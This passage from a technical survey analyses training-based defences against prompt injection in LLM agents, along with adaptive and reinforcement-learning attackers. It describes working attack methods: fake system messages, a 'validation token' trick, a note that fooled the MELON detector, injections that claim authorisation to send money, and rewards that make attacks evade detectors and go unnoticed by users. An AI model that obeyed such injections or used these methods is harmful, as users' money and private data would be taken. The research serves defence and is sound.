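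Both changes mattered on the 70-billion-parameter model. With self-generated answers, BU on AgentDojo was 15.5% when injections appeared only at the end and 84.5% when their position varied. With varied positions but the older model's answers, BU was again 15.5%. Answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave a BU of 57.7%. They also gave weaker security, with an InjecAgent ASR of 28.5% compared with 0.5% for self-generated answers. Good answers in the model's own style seem to work better for this training than better answers in another model's style.

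Meta SecAlign cut the undefended model's AgentDojo ASR from 14.7% to 1.9% and raised its utility under attack (UA) from 43.4% to 79.5%. The rise in utility is specific to this model, which often looped or failed to produce a usable tool call before training. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and stronger model. Its BU fell from 89.7% to 87.6% and its ASR from 26.7% to 2.2%. These results are probably a better guide to how the method affects a competent agent.

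These are good results for training that never involved an agent. The training examples were generic instructions with text attached, but the learned behaviour carried over to tool calling and web navigation. The training also did not make the model ignore every imperative sentence. When asked to rewrite imperative sentences without obeying them, the defended 70-billion-parameter model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, against 19.8% for the undefended one.

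The method also takes little compute. Building a StruQ or SecAlign input only requires joining strings, and a SecAlign run on Llama-7B took two hours on four A100 graphics processors. Chen and colleagues found that five SecAlign runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same results, and that SecAlign trained on a fifth of the data beat StruQ trained on all of it. The defended model needs no more compute to run than the original. With Meta SecAlign, a developer can adjust one scaling factor after training to move between the defended and undefended weights.

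However, the method depends on the software to mark which text the model should trust, and it trains the model to answer as if the data contained no instructions. This suits summarizing an email, but it suits the electricity bill less well because the user wants the agent to act on one of the instructions in the file. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Meta SecAlign offers no protection when the agent must work out for itself which part of its input to follow.

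### Three meanings of "fixed"

Critics of these methods call them "fixed" or "static", which can refer to three separate things.

The attacks may be fixed, in that someone writes them before training and they never respond to the defended model. Classical adversarial training, developed for image classifiers, instead solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x \in C(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

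For each clean example $\hat{x}$, the inner step searches the allowed alterations $C(\hat{x})$ for the one that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer step trains the model on it. SecAlign replaces the inner search with a prepared alteration $\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})$. Chen and colleagues did this because GCG took over 30 minutes per example, and they estimated that running it during training would take thousands of GPU hours even on their small dataset.

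The contexts may also be fixed, so the model never trains on situations that its own actions lead to. This is the imitation-learning problem from the previous section.

Finally, each training example may be a single response to one prompt, so the loss does not depend on whether a longer task succeeds.

| Method | Attacks | Contexts | Unit trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StruQ | Stray instructions inserted before training | Prepared prompts | One response |
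| SecAlign | Stray instructions inserted before training | Prepared prompts | One good and one bad response |
| Meta SecAlign | The same, at varied positions | Prepared prompts | One good and one bad response, both written by the undefended model |
| Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning | Injected tasks inserted into recordings before training | An expert's multi-step histories | Reasoning and action at one step |

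StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are fixed in all three ways. The model itself generates Meta SecAlign's answers, but it does so before training and on clean inputs, so they don't reflect how it behaves when attacked.

The three properties can vary separately. A developer could train an attacker to find injections and then use those injections for plain supervised training, one of the two options He and colleagues describe in *PIPETTE*. In their on-policy expert corrections, Lauffer and colleagues used supervised targets in contexts that the student had reached itself. A method can therefore be "supervised" whether its training data depend on the model a little or a lot.

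### Supervised training on the agent's own mistakes

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the last row of the table, uses the agent's failures without reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues started from recorded trajectories of an expert agent completing 402 user tasks with tools. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented 38 injected tasks, and a template turned them into injections. Each tool output in a trajectory then had a 50% chance of receiving an injection at a random position. This produced 3,698 attacked trajectories with 22,339 agent steps.

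At each step the agent in training proposes three actions, some of which may obey the injection. Claude compares them with the expert's action and writes a short piece of reasoning. It restates the user's goal, identifies any injection, and explains what would follow from the agent's bad proposals. If $h$ is the history up to that step, $c$ this reasoning and $a$ the expert's action, the loss for the step is

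$$-\log\big[\,p_\theta(c \mid h)\; p_\theta(a \mid h, c)\,\big].$$

The agent thus learns to produce the reasoning before the action. Unlike in StruQ, its mistakes influence the target text. But its proposed actions are never executed, and the history at the next step still comes from the expert, so the agent never practises recovering from a mistake such as wrongly sending money.

On AgentDojo, the method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B from 7.59% to 1.26%. Benign utility (BU) rose from 27.84% to 37.11%, and utility under attack (UA) rose from 23.08% to 29.08%. Meta SecAlign on the same model had a slightly lower ASR, 0.95%, but a BU of 23.71%. In counts, the method's model was hijacked in 12 of 949 attacked cases and completed 36 of 97 clean tasks, while Meta SecAlign was hijacked in 9 and completed 23. On Qwen3-8B, the method reduced ASR from 16.97% to 1.05%, but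 BU also fell, from 60.82% to 51.55%.

Wang and colleagues then used RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning against one particular target. On InjecAgent, the ASR against Meta SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B climbed above 60%, while their own agent ended below 20%. They also retrained the Qwen agent without parts of the reasoning:

- With the full reasoning, the final ASR was 17.0%.
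- With the user's goal and the injection identified, but no analysis of the agent's own proposals, it was 65.0%.
- With no added reasoning at all, it was 60.0%.

All three cases used the same attacks, histories and expert actions, so training on prepared attacks does not by itself make a defence fail. The content of the target text matters a great deal. However, the comparison with RL-Hammer may make the method look stronger than it is. RL-Hammer's attacker learns by GRPO, so it could have little to learn from if its success rate against the target model starts near 0%. The test also did not measure utility.

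### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a joint effort by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, put twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections under much heavier attack. Most had originally reported an ASR near zero. All the attacks followed one loop, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them against the defended model, keeps the promising ones and updates its method. The loop came in four forms:

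- a search that followed the model's gradients;
- an attacking model trained with GRPO;
- a genetic search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts;
- an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the form of attack they expected to work best and set no tight limit on compute. They wanted to know whether the defence could be broken, and did not try to measure the effort required.

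The GRPO-trained attacker was allowed to put text before the data when attacking StruQ, and it succeeded in every case tested. Most of its attacks imitated system messages. One claimed that an output pipeline needed a "validation token" on the first line of the answer, where the token was the word the attacker wanted the model to output. Against Meta SecAlign, the genetic search reached an attack success rate of 96% on AgentDojo, compared with 2% for static attacks.

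Other kinds of defence did little better. Two prompting methods had an ASR as low as 1% under AgentDojo's own attacks and above 95% under the search. Three of four detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. An attacker who knew this design reached an ASR of 95% by adding a note that told any system only summarising the file to ignore the injected instruction.

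The 96% for Meta SecAlign measures how often a determined attacker's search finds an injection that works. An attacker who can send only one email and never sees the agent's reaction would do worse, although anyone with access to the same public model can search privately and send only the finished text. Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the twelve defences by these figures, because the tests differed between defences. In the 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and they report an ASR of 47.1% in their own GCG test of the 70-billion-parameter version.

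The RETA paper (He et al.) compares seven defences more uniformly, testing them all on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B as the agent. For each defence, it records the ASR of the most successful static attack and the most successful of six adaptive attacks. Averaged over the defences, ASR rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B the rise was 11.5 percentage points. Meta SecAlign was the only fine-tuned defence of the seven, so the average mostly reflects prompts, filters and detection schemes.

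Some of that rise may come from the design of the test. The adaptive cases were a small subset that He and colleagues selected as vulnerable, while the static figure covers the full set. The adaptive figure is also the highest of six rates, and chance inflates the highest rate when each is measured on so few cases. Nasr and colleagues also found higher rates under adaptive attacks, but the 20-point gap here is a rough estimate.

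He et al. attribute the failures to pattern recognition. They argue that a fine-tuned model has learned what training injections look like and never checks whether its next action follows from the user's request. Their example is an injection that contains no command. It reads like a colleague's report of finished work, identifies Alice as the most active member of a channel, and mentions a link as a way to celebrate her contributions. The example is plausible, but one successful injection cannot establish why a model failed. The Qwen results from Wang et al. also complicate the explanation, since an agent trained to restate the user's goal and point out the injection still had an ASR of 65.0%.

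StruQ's failure helps separate the three meanings of "fixed". The test used one prompt and one response, so the agent had no earlier actions that could go wrong and no long task to abandon. Prepared contexts and the short training unit therefore cannot explain the failure. The prepared attacks remain the most likely cause, though the loss function may also have contributed.

Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson from image classifiers, where training against prepared or weak attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Only searching for attacks inside the training loop produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. For a tool-using agent, the search would have to produce thousands of working injections with a practical amount of computation, which GCG could not do.

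## Training an attacker with reinforcement learning

GCG is slow partly because it starts over on every example. A developer can instead train a language model to write injections, so that what it learns from attacking one task helps it attack the next. This method also needs no gradients from the target agent, so it works on agents that call tools.

### The attacker's decision problem

Wang and colleagues describe an InjecAgent case in which a user asks an agent to open a recipe for blueberry scones, and the recipe page contains a request to send $500 from the user's Venmo account to a stranger's bank account. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B ignored the original request. After 20 passes through its training data, an attacking model had learned to surround the request with claims that all authorisation was complete and instructions to act without explanation, and Llama then made the transfer.

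The attacking model's context $x$ contains the injected task (send the $500) and, in some systems, the user task and the page as well. Its action is a text $d$, drawn from its policy $\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)$. Software plants $d$ in the data channel, the target agent runs, and a check on the finished trajectory $\tau'$ gives the reward $r(\tau')$. Training adjusts the attacker's weights $\phi$ to maximise the average reward:

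$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(\tau')\,\big].$$

The update changes only how likely the attacker is to write each of its texts. The target can therefore be a commercial model whose weights are secret, as long as the developer can send it poisoned data and see what it does.

Three systems train an attacker with reinforcement learning. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced PISmith, and *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduced AutoInject. The AutoInject group is different from the one that developed SecAlign.

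| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | AutoInject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
| Context | Injected task | Injected task, user task, document | Injected task, user task |
| Action | An injection | An injection | Up to 30 tokens added to a fixed injection |
| Reward | Injected task done | Injected task done | Injected task done, user task done, and a judge's opinion |
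| Access to the target | Queries; sees tool calls | Queries; sees outputs | Queries; sees whether each task was done |
| Remedy for missing signal | A second, easier target | More exploration; extra weight on rare successes | The judge's opinion |

### When every attempt fails

All three systems use GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability

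$$1 - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts per group and a success rate of 10%, the chance that a group provides a learning signal is 57%. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.8%, so the attacker would need about 1,000 agent runs for each useful group. In practice, Wen and colleagues found that plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B but stayed near zero against well-defended models. A developer training a model on mathematics can start with easier problems, but the target's defences determine how difficult the attacker's task is.

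Wen and colleagues' main remedy was to test every injection on two targets, the defended model and an undefended Llama. An injection earns 1 if it works on both, $\alpha$ if it works only on the defended model, and $1-\alpha$ if it works only on Llama. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and, out of eight injections, one works on both targets, two work only on Llama and five fail. The advantages are +2.12 for the injection that works on both, +0.71 for each that works only on Llama, and −0.71 for each failure. Even if nothing works on the defended model, the attacker can learn from its successes on Llama. Training on Llama first and switching to the defended model later did not work, because the attacker had already settled on tricks that did not transfer.

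They also dropped GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model, since an attacker has no general abilities worth preserving. To stop the attacker writing endless repetitive text, they counted an attack as successful only if it also followed a set format. When they tried a small separate reward for the format, the attacker learned to follow the format instead of improving its attacks.

Yin and colleagues suspect that an attacker can learn the wrong strategies from training against an undefended target. PISmith trains against the defended target alone and changes the GRPO update in two ways. The first change is a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the attacker's word choices are. After a rare success, plain GRPO makes that text more probable, so later attempts resemble it and the attacker stops exploring too early. To counter this, the bonus is ten times as strong when no attempts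 succeed as when half do. It applies only while entropy is below a cap, because without the cap the attacker would drift into random strings.

The second change multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + 4 \cdot \frac{0.5 - \bar r}{0.5},$$

where $\bar r$ is the share of the group that succeeded, as long as that share is below one half. PISmith uses groups of 15. If one attempt succeeds, its ordinary advantage is +3.74 and each of the 14 failures gets −0.27, so the success and the failures have equal total weight. The multiplier is about 4.5, which raises the success to +16.7. Yin and colleagues' reasoning is that a failure shows only that one wording did not work, while a success reveals an actual weakness.

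Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of attempts. Adding only the extra weight on successes raised this to 9%, adding only the entropy bonus raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. The small gain from the extra weight alone makes sense, since it can't help until the attacker finds some successful attacks.

Of the three, only AutoInject rewards some failed attacks on the target more than others without using a second target. A judge, usually GPT-4o-mini, compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. On AgentDojo's banking suite, adding the judge raised the attack success rate against GPT-5-nano from 25.0% to 36.6%. It made little difference against GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target (95.1% without the judge and 97.7% with it).

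Chen, Zhang and Tramèr reduce the weight on the judge's score from 0.8 to 0.1 during training, but GRPO can cancel this reduction. If all eight attempts in a group end the same way, only the judge's scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the weight. Small differences in the judge's scores then produce advantages as large as real successes would, and the attacker learns to write whatever the judge scores highly.

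### Success rates and transfer

Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on 310 InjecAgent cases and tested it on 100 others. Trained against each target in turn, it succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o and Meta-SecAlign-8B, 92% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% against GPT-5. Handwritten attacks succeeded in at most 5% of cases against each commercial model. The paper's text gives a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its own results for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 are lower.

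The attacks transferred unevenly to models the attackers had not trained against. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded in 70% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B and 56% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1% against GPT-5 and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded in 99% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B and 11% against GPT-4o.

On AgentDojo, where an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the whole injected task, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Wen and colleagues gave these agents the same tasks as ordinary user requests, the agents completed only 63% and 40% of them, respectively. Many of the attacks may therefore have failed because the agent could not do the task, rather than because it resisted the injection.

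Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on 100 question-answering examples and tested it on 13 sets of tasks, 12 of them new. These tasks involve no tools, and the injected tasks include adding a phishing link to an answer. The 87% against Meta-SecAlign-8B comes from this test. RL-Hammer, retrained on the same data with the same attacking model, reached 48%. The gap was much smaller on InjecAgent, where PISmith reached 99% and RL-Hammer 98% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, and 95% and 86% respectively against GPT-5-nano.

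On AgentDojo, PISmith's ASR per attempt was 62% against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano. Adding training cases from AgentDyn raised the GPT-5-nano figure to 52%. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on half of the workspace suite's injected tasks and tested it on the full benchmark, so the test partly overlaps with the training data. They also supplied some of the strategy. In the question-answering tests, for instance, they instructed the attacker to present the injected task as a newly required step in the user's task. Plain GRPO reached only 5% with the same instructions, so the instructions cannot account for most of PISmith's success.

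AutoInject trains a new generator for each pair of user task and injected task, with up to 260 tries against the target. Over AgentDojo's 949 pairs, its attack success rate was 58.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best handwritten template. Much of that gap may come from having more tries. On the banking suite, repeated sampling from the same small generator, with no training and no judge, succeeded in 90.5% of cases against GPT-4.1-nano and 17.4% against GPT-5-nano. Learning helped mainly against GPT-5-nano, the harder target, where the full method doubled the success rate. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, AutoInject succeeded on 7 of the 32 pairs (21.9%) in a hard subset.

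Chen, Zhang and Tramèr tested transfer by reusing suffixes found against GPT-5-nano, unchanged, on eight pairs from all four suites. The suffixes succeeded in 48.3% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 55.8% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 25.0% and 0% for RL-Hammer. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and RL-Hammer had only 3,900 training queries, compared with about 99,000 attempts in its original InjecAgent runs (310 cases with eight attempts each over 40 passes). Some transferable suffixes look like nonsense. One string built around a repeated liturgical word worked on 70 of the 949 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on only 2 with GPT-5-nano.

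### Attacks the user would not notice

AutoInject's reward gives a weight of 0.7 to the injected task and 0.3 to the user task. Leaving out the judge's score, the bill-paying agent's possible endings earn the attacker these rewards:

| How the run ends | RL-Hammer and PISmith | AutoInject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays the bill and sends the attacker $1,000 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Sends the attacker $1,000 and never pays the bill | 1 | 0.7 |
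| Pays the bill and nothing else | 0 | 0.3 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 |

RL-Hammer and PISmith give the same reward for a theft whether or not the agent also pays the user's bill. But if the bill goes unpaid, the user will get a reminder and may look into what happened. AutoInject gives a higher reward when the bill is paid, which pushes its generator towards texts that let the agent complete the user's task.

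The evidence that this works is weaker than it first appears. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr report utility under attack (UA) of 98.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well above the 75.0% it scored with no attack, and attribute the difference to the reward. However, they count a pair as a success if any successful attack also leaves the user task complete, and when no attack succeeds they credit the agent for finishing the user task. The no-attack figure doesn't allow for repeated tries. An agent with a 75% chance of completing a task has a 98% chance of completing it at least once in three independent runs.

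The transfer tests avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. When the injected task stayed fixed and only the user task changed, GPT-4o-mini's utility was 42.1% with AutoInject's suffixes and 45.8% with RL-Hammer, which has no reward for utility. In the test across suites, the suffixes succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55.8% of cases but cut its utility from 50.0% to 6.7%, a drop that users would notice.

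The same approach can hide an attack from detection software. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, a language-model detector flagged 85% of RL-Hammer's injections. After they added a reward for evading the detector, it flagged none, and the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 97%. An agent that checks with its user is harder to attack without the user noticing. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which prevented the AgentDojo test from working but may be a good defence.

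A developer who attacks an agent in a sandbox can check after every run whether the agent completed the user's task and the attacker's, which an outside attacker can rarely do. Attacks that succeed while the agent still completes the user's task are worth finding because users are least likely to report them.

### What a defender gains over search

Yin and colleagues counted the queries each method needed for 1,700 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Training PISmith took 15,000 queries, and writing ten injections for every case took another 17,000. Of those injections, 87% worked, nearly 15,000 in all, so PISmith used roughly two queries per success, including training. Tree of Attacks with Pruning used 82,110 queries and succeeded on about 200 cases, or roughly 400 queries per success.

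The advantage is smaller against weak defences. Against Meta's PromptGuard filter, the best search method succeeded in 92% of cases and a single PISmith attempt in 89%. A developer who wants to test a few tasks thoroughly may reasonably prefer search. A trained attacker becomes worthwhile for attacking hundreds of tasks, because the training compute is spread over all of them.

AutoInject does not offer this saving in its main form. Using the full budget for one pair takes about an hour and a half on one GPU, so 949 pairs could take up to two months. *PIPETTE* therefore treats AutoInject as a way to test a finished agent and uses shared attackers like RL-Hammer and PISmith to produce training data. It starts the attacker from a copy of the agent, so the developer needs no stronger model, and saves every injection that works at any point in the attacker's training. This yields thousands of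 examples, although many may be rewordings of one trick.

Attacks collected this way may also go out of date. An RL-Hammer attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded 1% of the time against GPT-5, which shows how closely an attacker can fit its target. Training an agent on a batch of injections also changes the target. The developer can retrain the attacker as the agent changes, as OpenAI does with an attacker called GPT-Red.

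## Training attacker and defender at the same time (ARLAS and DMAST)

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, train the attacker in the same run as the agent, so the attacks change as the agent learns to resist them. Their system, ARLAS, came out of Google in October 2025. (Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning, whose first two authors are also called Wang and Li, is a different method.)

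### How an ARLAS episode runs

ARLAS trains a web agent in BrowserGym. Wang and colleagues put invented private details about the user, such as an email address and a password, into the agent's prompt and told the agent to use them only when the task requires it. The attacker wins if the agent puts any of these details into a tool call. In one example, the user wants the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco. The attacker adds a request for a "technical support ticket" to the search results, and the agent types the user's name and email address into the page before booking anything.

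Training starts with imitation because small models rarely complete web tasks or write injections that work, so reinforcement learning would have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore had larger models play both attacker and agent in 10,000 episodes. Gemma 3 27B provided examples for Gemma 3 12B, and Qwen3 32B for Qwen3 14B. The researchers kept the episodes in which either side reached its goal and fine-tuned two copies of the smaller model, one on the successful attackers' injections and one on the successful agents' actions.

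The reinforcement learning that follows repeats a short loop:

1. The attacker reads the current page and the user's task and writes an injection. Software inserts it at a random line of the page's text.
2. The agent reads the altered page and chooses a tool call.
3. The browser carries out the call, and the attacker writes a new injection for the resulting page. This continues for at most five steps.
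4. Both models receive a reward for how the episode ended. GRPO compares 16 episodes of the same task and updates each model on its own rewards.

This attacker has more freedom than most real attackers because it has access to the user's request and can write on every page the agent visits. It does not have access to the private data.

### What the rewards encourage

| How the episode ends | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
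| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent reveals private data | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, where one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The last row isn't zero-sum, since both players lose when the task simply fails.

Without this exception, the attacker would earn +1 whenever the task failed. It could then win by filling the page with garbage, and the agent would train on vandalised pages instead of attempts to steal data. Under the rewards in the table, the attacker is rewarded only for a leak. The agent can't protect itself by giving up, because stopping lowers its reward as much as a leak does.

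Because a leak and a failure earn the agent the same reward, the attacker can get better at stealing data on a task the agent can't yet complete, while the agent gets no signal to stop leaking. Suppose the agent leaks data in two of four attempts at a task and fails without leaking in the other two. All four of its rewards are −1, so every advantage is zero and ARLAS discards the attempts. The attacker still learns, because its rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Wang and colleagues trained only on tasks that Gemma 3 27B completed more than 20% of the time, which should make such cases less common. A heavier penalty for leaks would also help, but it would increase the agent's incentive to give up.

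The rule for detecting leaks also limits what the agent learns. ARLAS checks the agent's tool calls for the private strings, so it would miss a password typed backwards, and the attacker would get no reward for obtaining one. An episode ends as soon as the agent leaks something, so the agent gets no training in what to do afterwards, such as warning the user and finishing the task.

### Cycling and the memory of old attacks

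Two models trained against each other can cycle through the same strategies without making lasting progress. Suppose the attacker can either show a fake error message (pattern A) or pose as technical support (pattern B). The table gives invented attack success rates (ASR) for three versions of the agent.

| Agent | Pattern A | Pattern B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resists only A | 10% | 60% | 35% |
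| Resists only B | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Resists both | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If each model trains only against the latest version of the other, the agent never settles on the third row. While the attacker uses B, the agent does best by resisting only B, which keeps the ASR at 10%. The attacker then switches to A and succeeds 60% of the time. The agent relearns its defence against A and forgets the one against B, so the attacker switches back. A developer who measured the ASR just after each update to the agent would see only 10% every time.

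If the agent faces both patterns equally often, each specialised defence averages 35% and the general one 15%, so training favours the general one. ARLAS tries to create this situation with population-based training, an idea from 1990s research on competitive evolution. It saves a copy of the attacker at every iteration and trains the agent in each episode against one drawn at random from all the copies so far.

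The attacker trains only against the newest agent. If it also trained against older agents, it could earn rewards by repeating attacks that work only on them.

Keeping earlier attackers leaves less training against the newest one, which appears in only about 7% of the agent's episodes by the fifteenth iteration. The 16 episodes that GRPO compares may have attackers of very different strength, so the agent can get an above-average reward merely because it drew a weak opponent. The population also contains only tricks that some version of the attacker has found.

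### What an equilibrium would guarantee

If the cycling stopped, training might settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. In the table above, one equilibrium pairs the agent that resists both patterns with an attacker that uses each pattern half the time. The attacker gains nothing by changing the mix, and the agent would do worse with either specialised defence. The ASR at this equilibrium is still 15%, so reaching an equilibrium does not by itself make the agent safe.

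*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, but about jailbreaks of chat models, which only have to answer a prompt. It introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent or an innocent one to look harmful, and the defender answers the result. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe response to every possible prompt.

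In the game they analyse, a judge scores each response −1 if it is unsafe and 0 or more if it is safe. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker to lower it. Let $V^*$ be the average score at equilibrium and $\pi_D^*$ the defender's policy there. For any prompt $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y, \pi_D^*(y))\big] \;\ge\; V^* \;\ge\; 0.$$

The left inequality holds because the attacker could send $y$ every time, and at equilibrium no such change can push the score below $V^*$. The right inequality holds because the defender could refuse every prompt, which never scores below 0, and at equilibrium this change can't raise the score above $V^*$. An unsafe response to $y$ would score −1, so the defender can't be giving one.

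The proof depends on several conditions:

- Refusing must always score at least 0.
- One player's gain must equal the other's loss.
- The judge must recognise every unsafe response, since "safe" means only that the judge scored it so.
- The defender must give one fixed response to each prompt. If it samples its responses, as language models usually do, the inequality limits only the average score. A defender that answered some prompt harmfully half the time and earned +1 for its safe answers would still average 0.

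Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. Their actual reward also includes terms outside the zero-sum game, such as one for keeping the original intent of a rewritten prompt. They argue that the theorem still applies if these terms and the ban on refusing innocent requests are treated as constraints on what the players may do. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints rule out. Repairing the proof would require assuming that some permitted defender is always safe.

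Nobody can confirm that a finite training run has reached equilibrium, because that would require showing that no possible text lowers the defender's score. We know only that this attacker did not find such a text in training. In Self-RedTeam's runs, which stopped after 200 steps, the judge eventually rated nearly all of the defender's responses harmless. But PAIR, a separate attack that keeps revising a single prompt, still succeeded in 10.8% of cases against the trained Qwen2.5-14B (down from 21.8%) and in 18.5% against the 7-billion-parameter version (down from 30.5%).

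The guarantee doesn't carry over well to tool-using agents. Refusing is a safe fallback in a chat, but in ARLAS an agent that stops receives a reward of −1, the same as for leaking the password. The right-hand inequality therefore fails. The game also isn't zero-sum.

### Evidence from chat models, and a game that is openly not zero-sum

Self-RedTeam's experiments support co-training more strongly than its theorem does. Liu and colleagues compared co-training with reinforcement learning against a fixed set of attacks. The original Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 74.2% of adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and co-training to 37.2%. Both trained models received the same extra fine-tuning to preserve conversational quality.

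Co-training also kept the attacker from relying mostly on one tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, according to a GPT-4o classifier given a list of 35 tactics. The co-trained attacker used its most common tactic in at most 30% of its attacks. Classifying tactics measures the variety of strategies more directly than counting different wordings would, but it depends on GPT-4o labelling the attacks correctly.

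In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to the zero-sum setup. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their system, AdvGame, rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. It rewards the defender for deflecting harmful requests to something safe and complying with harmless ones. The attacker therefore gets no reward for gibberish. ARLAS reaches a similar result by giving the attacker a reward of −1 when the agent merely fails.

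Like ARLAS, Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender, while Self-RedTeam and DMAST use one model for both. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that will write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender, and that opposite goals in one set of weights can interfere with each other.

Paulus and colleagues prove that the game in AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium if a policy works like a table with a separate entry for every possible text. In such a table, the best response to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. Real models share their weights across all prompts and learn only from the ones they see in training, which is the reason for training an attacker. The proof therefore has little bearing on a trained network, and Paulus and colleagues do not claim that the equilibrium is safe.

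*MAGIC* (2026) is another co-training system for chat. A Llama model trained with a changing attacker complied with 84% of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 68% when only the defender was trained. Jailbreaks succeeded at nearly the same low rate in both cases.

### How much ARLAS improved the agents

Wang and colleagues tested each saved version of the agent against each saved version of the attacker on web tasks that neither had trained on. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, including utility under attack (UA) and benign utility (BU).

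| Agent | ASR, final attacker | UA, final attacker | BU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 55% | 15% | 38% |
| After imitation | 53% | 22% | 50% |
| After 5 iterations | 45% | 25% | 51% |
| After 10 iterations | 42% | 30% | 54% |
| After 15 iterations | 37% | 33% | 56% |

Imitation accounts for 12 of the 18 points gained in ordinary competence (BU), but nearly all the improvement in security comes from reinforcement learning. Over the whole process, the ASR fell by 18 points and UA rose by 18. The share of episodes in which the agent neither leaked anything nor finished the task stayed at 30%, so the agent did not become more secure by giving up more often.

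Still, an agent that reveals private data in 37% of attacked episodes is not safe, and the attacker was improving faster than the agent. When both came from the same stage of training, the ASR was 2% for the original models, 22% after imitation, 24% after five iterations, 31% after ten and 37% after fifteen. The ASR was still rising when the run stopped, which suggests that the attacker and agent had not reached an equilibrium.

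Training did not clearly improve the security of Qwen3 14B. The final attacker's ASR was 12% against the original agent, between 10% and 14% against the intermediate agents, and 17% against the final agent. UA rose from 30% to 38%. Wang and colleagues point out that Qwen resisted injections well from the start, which left less to improve. Its attacker was also much weaker than Gemma's, so the agent had less to learn from.

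The researchers also compared ARLAS with four other ways of training Gemma. The first trained the agent only to complete tasks, with no attacks. The second used ARLAS without the population, so the agent trained against only the latest attacker. The third was SPAG, an earlier method for text games, which also pairs the latest attacker and agent but uses a different training objective. The fourth was automated red-teaming, in which a frozen language model improves its injections by evolutionary search and only the agent is trained.

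| Training | ASR, ARLAS attacker | Average ASR, four attackers | ASR, AgentDojo | BU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
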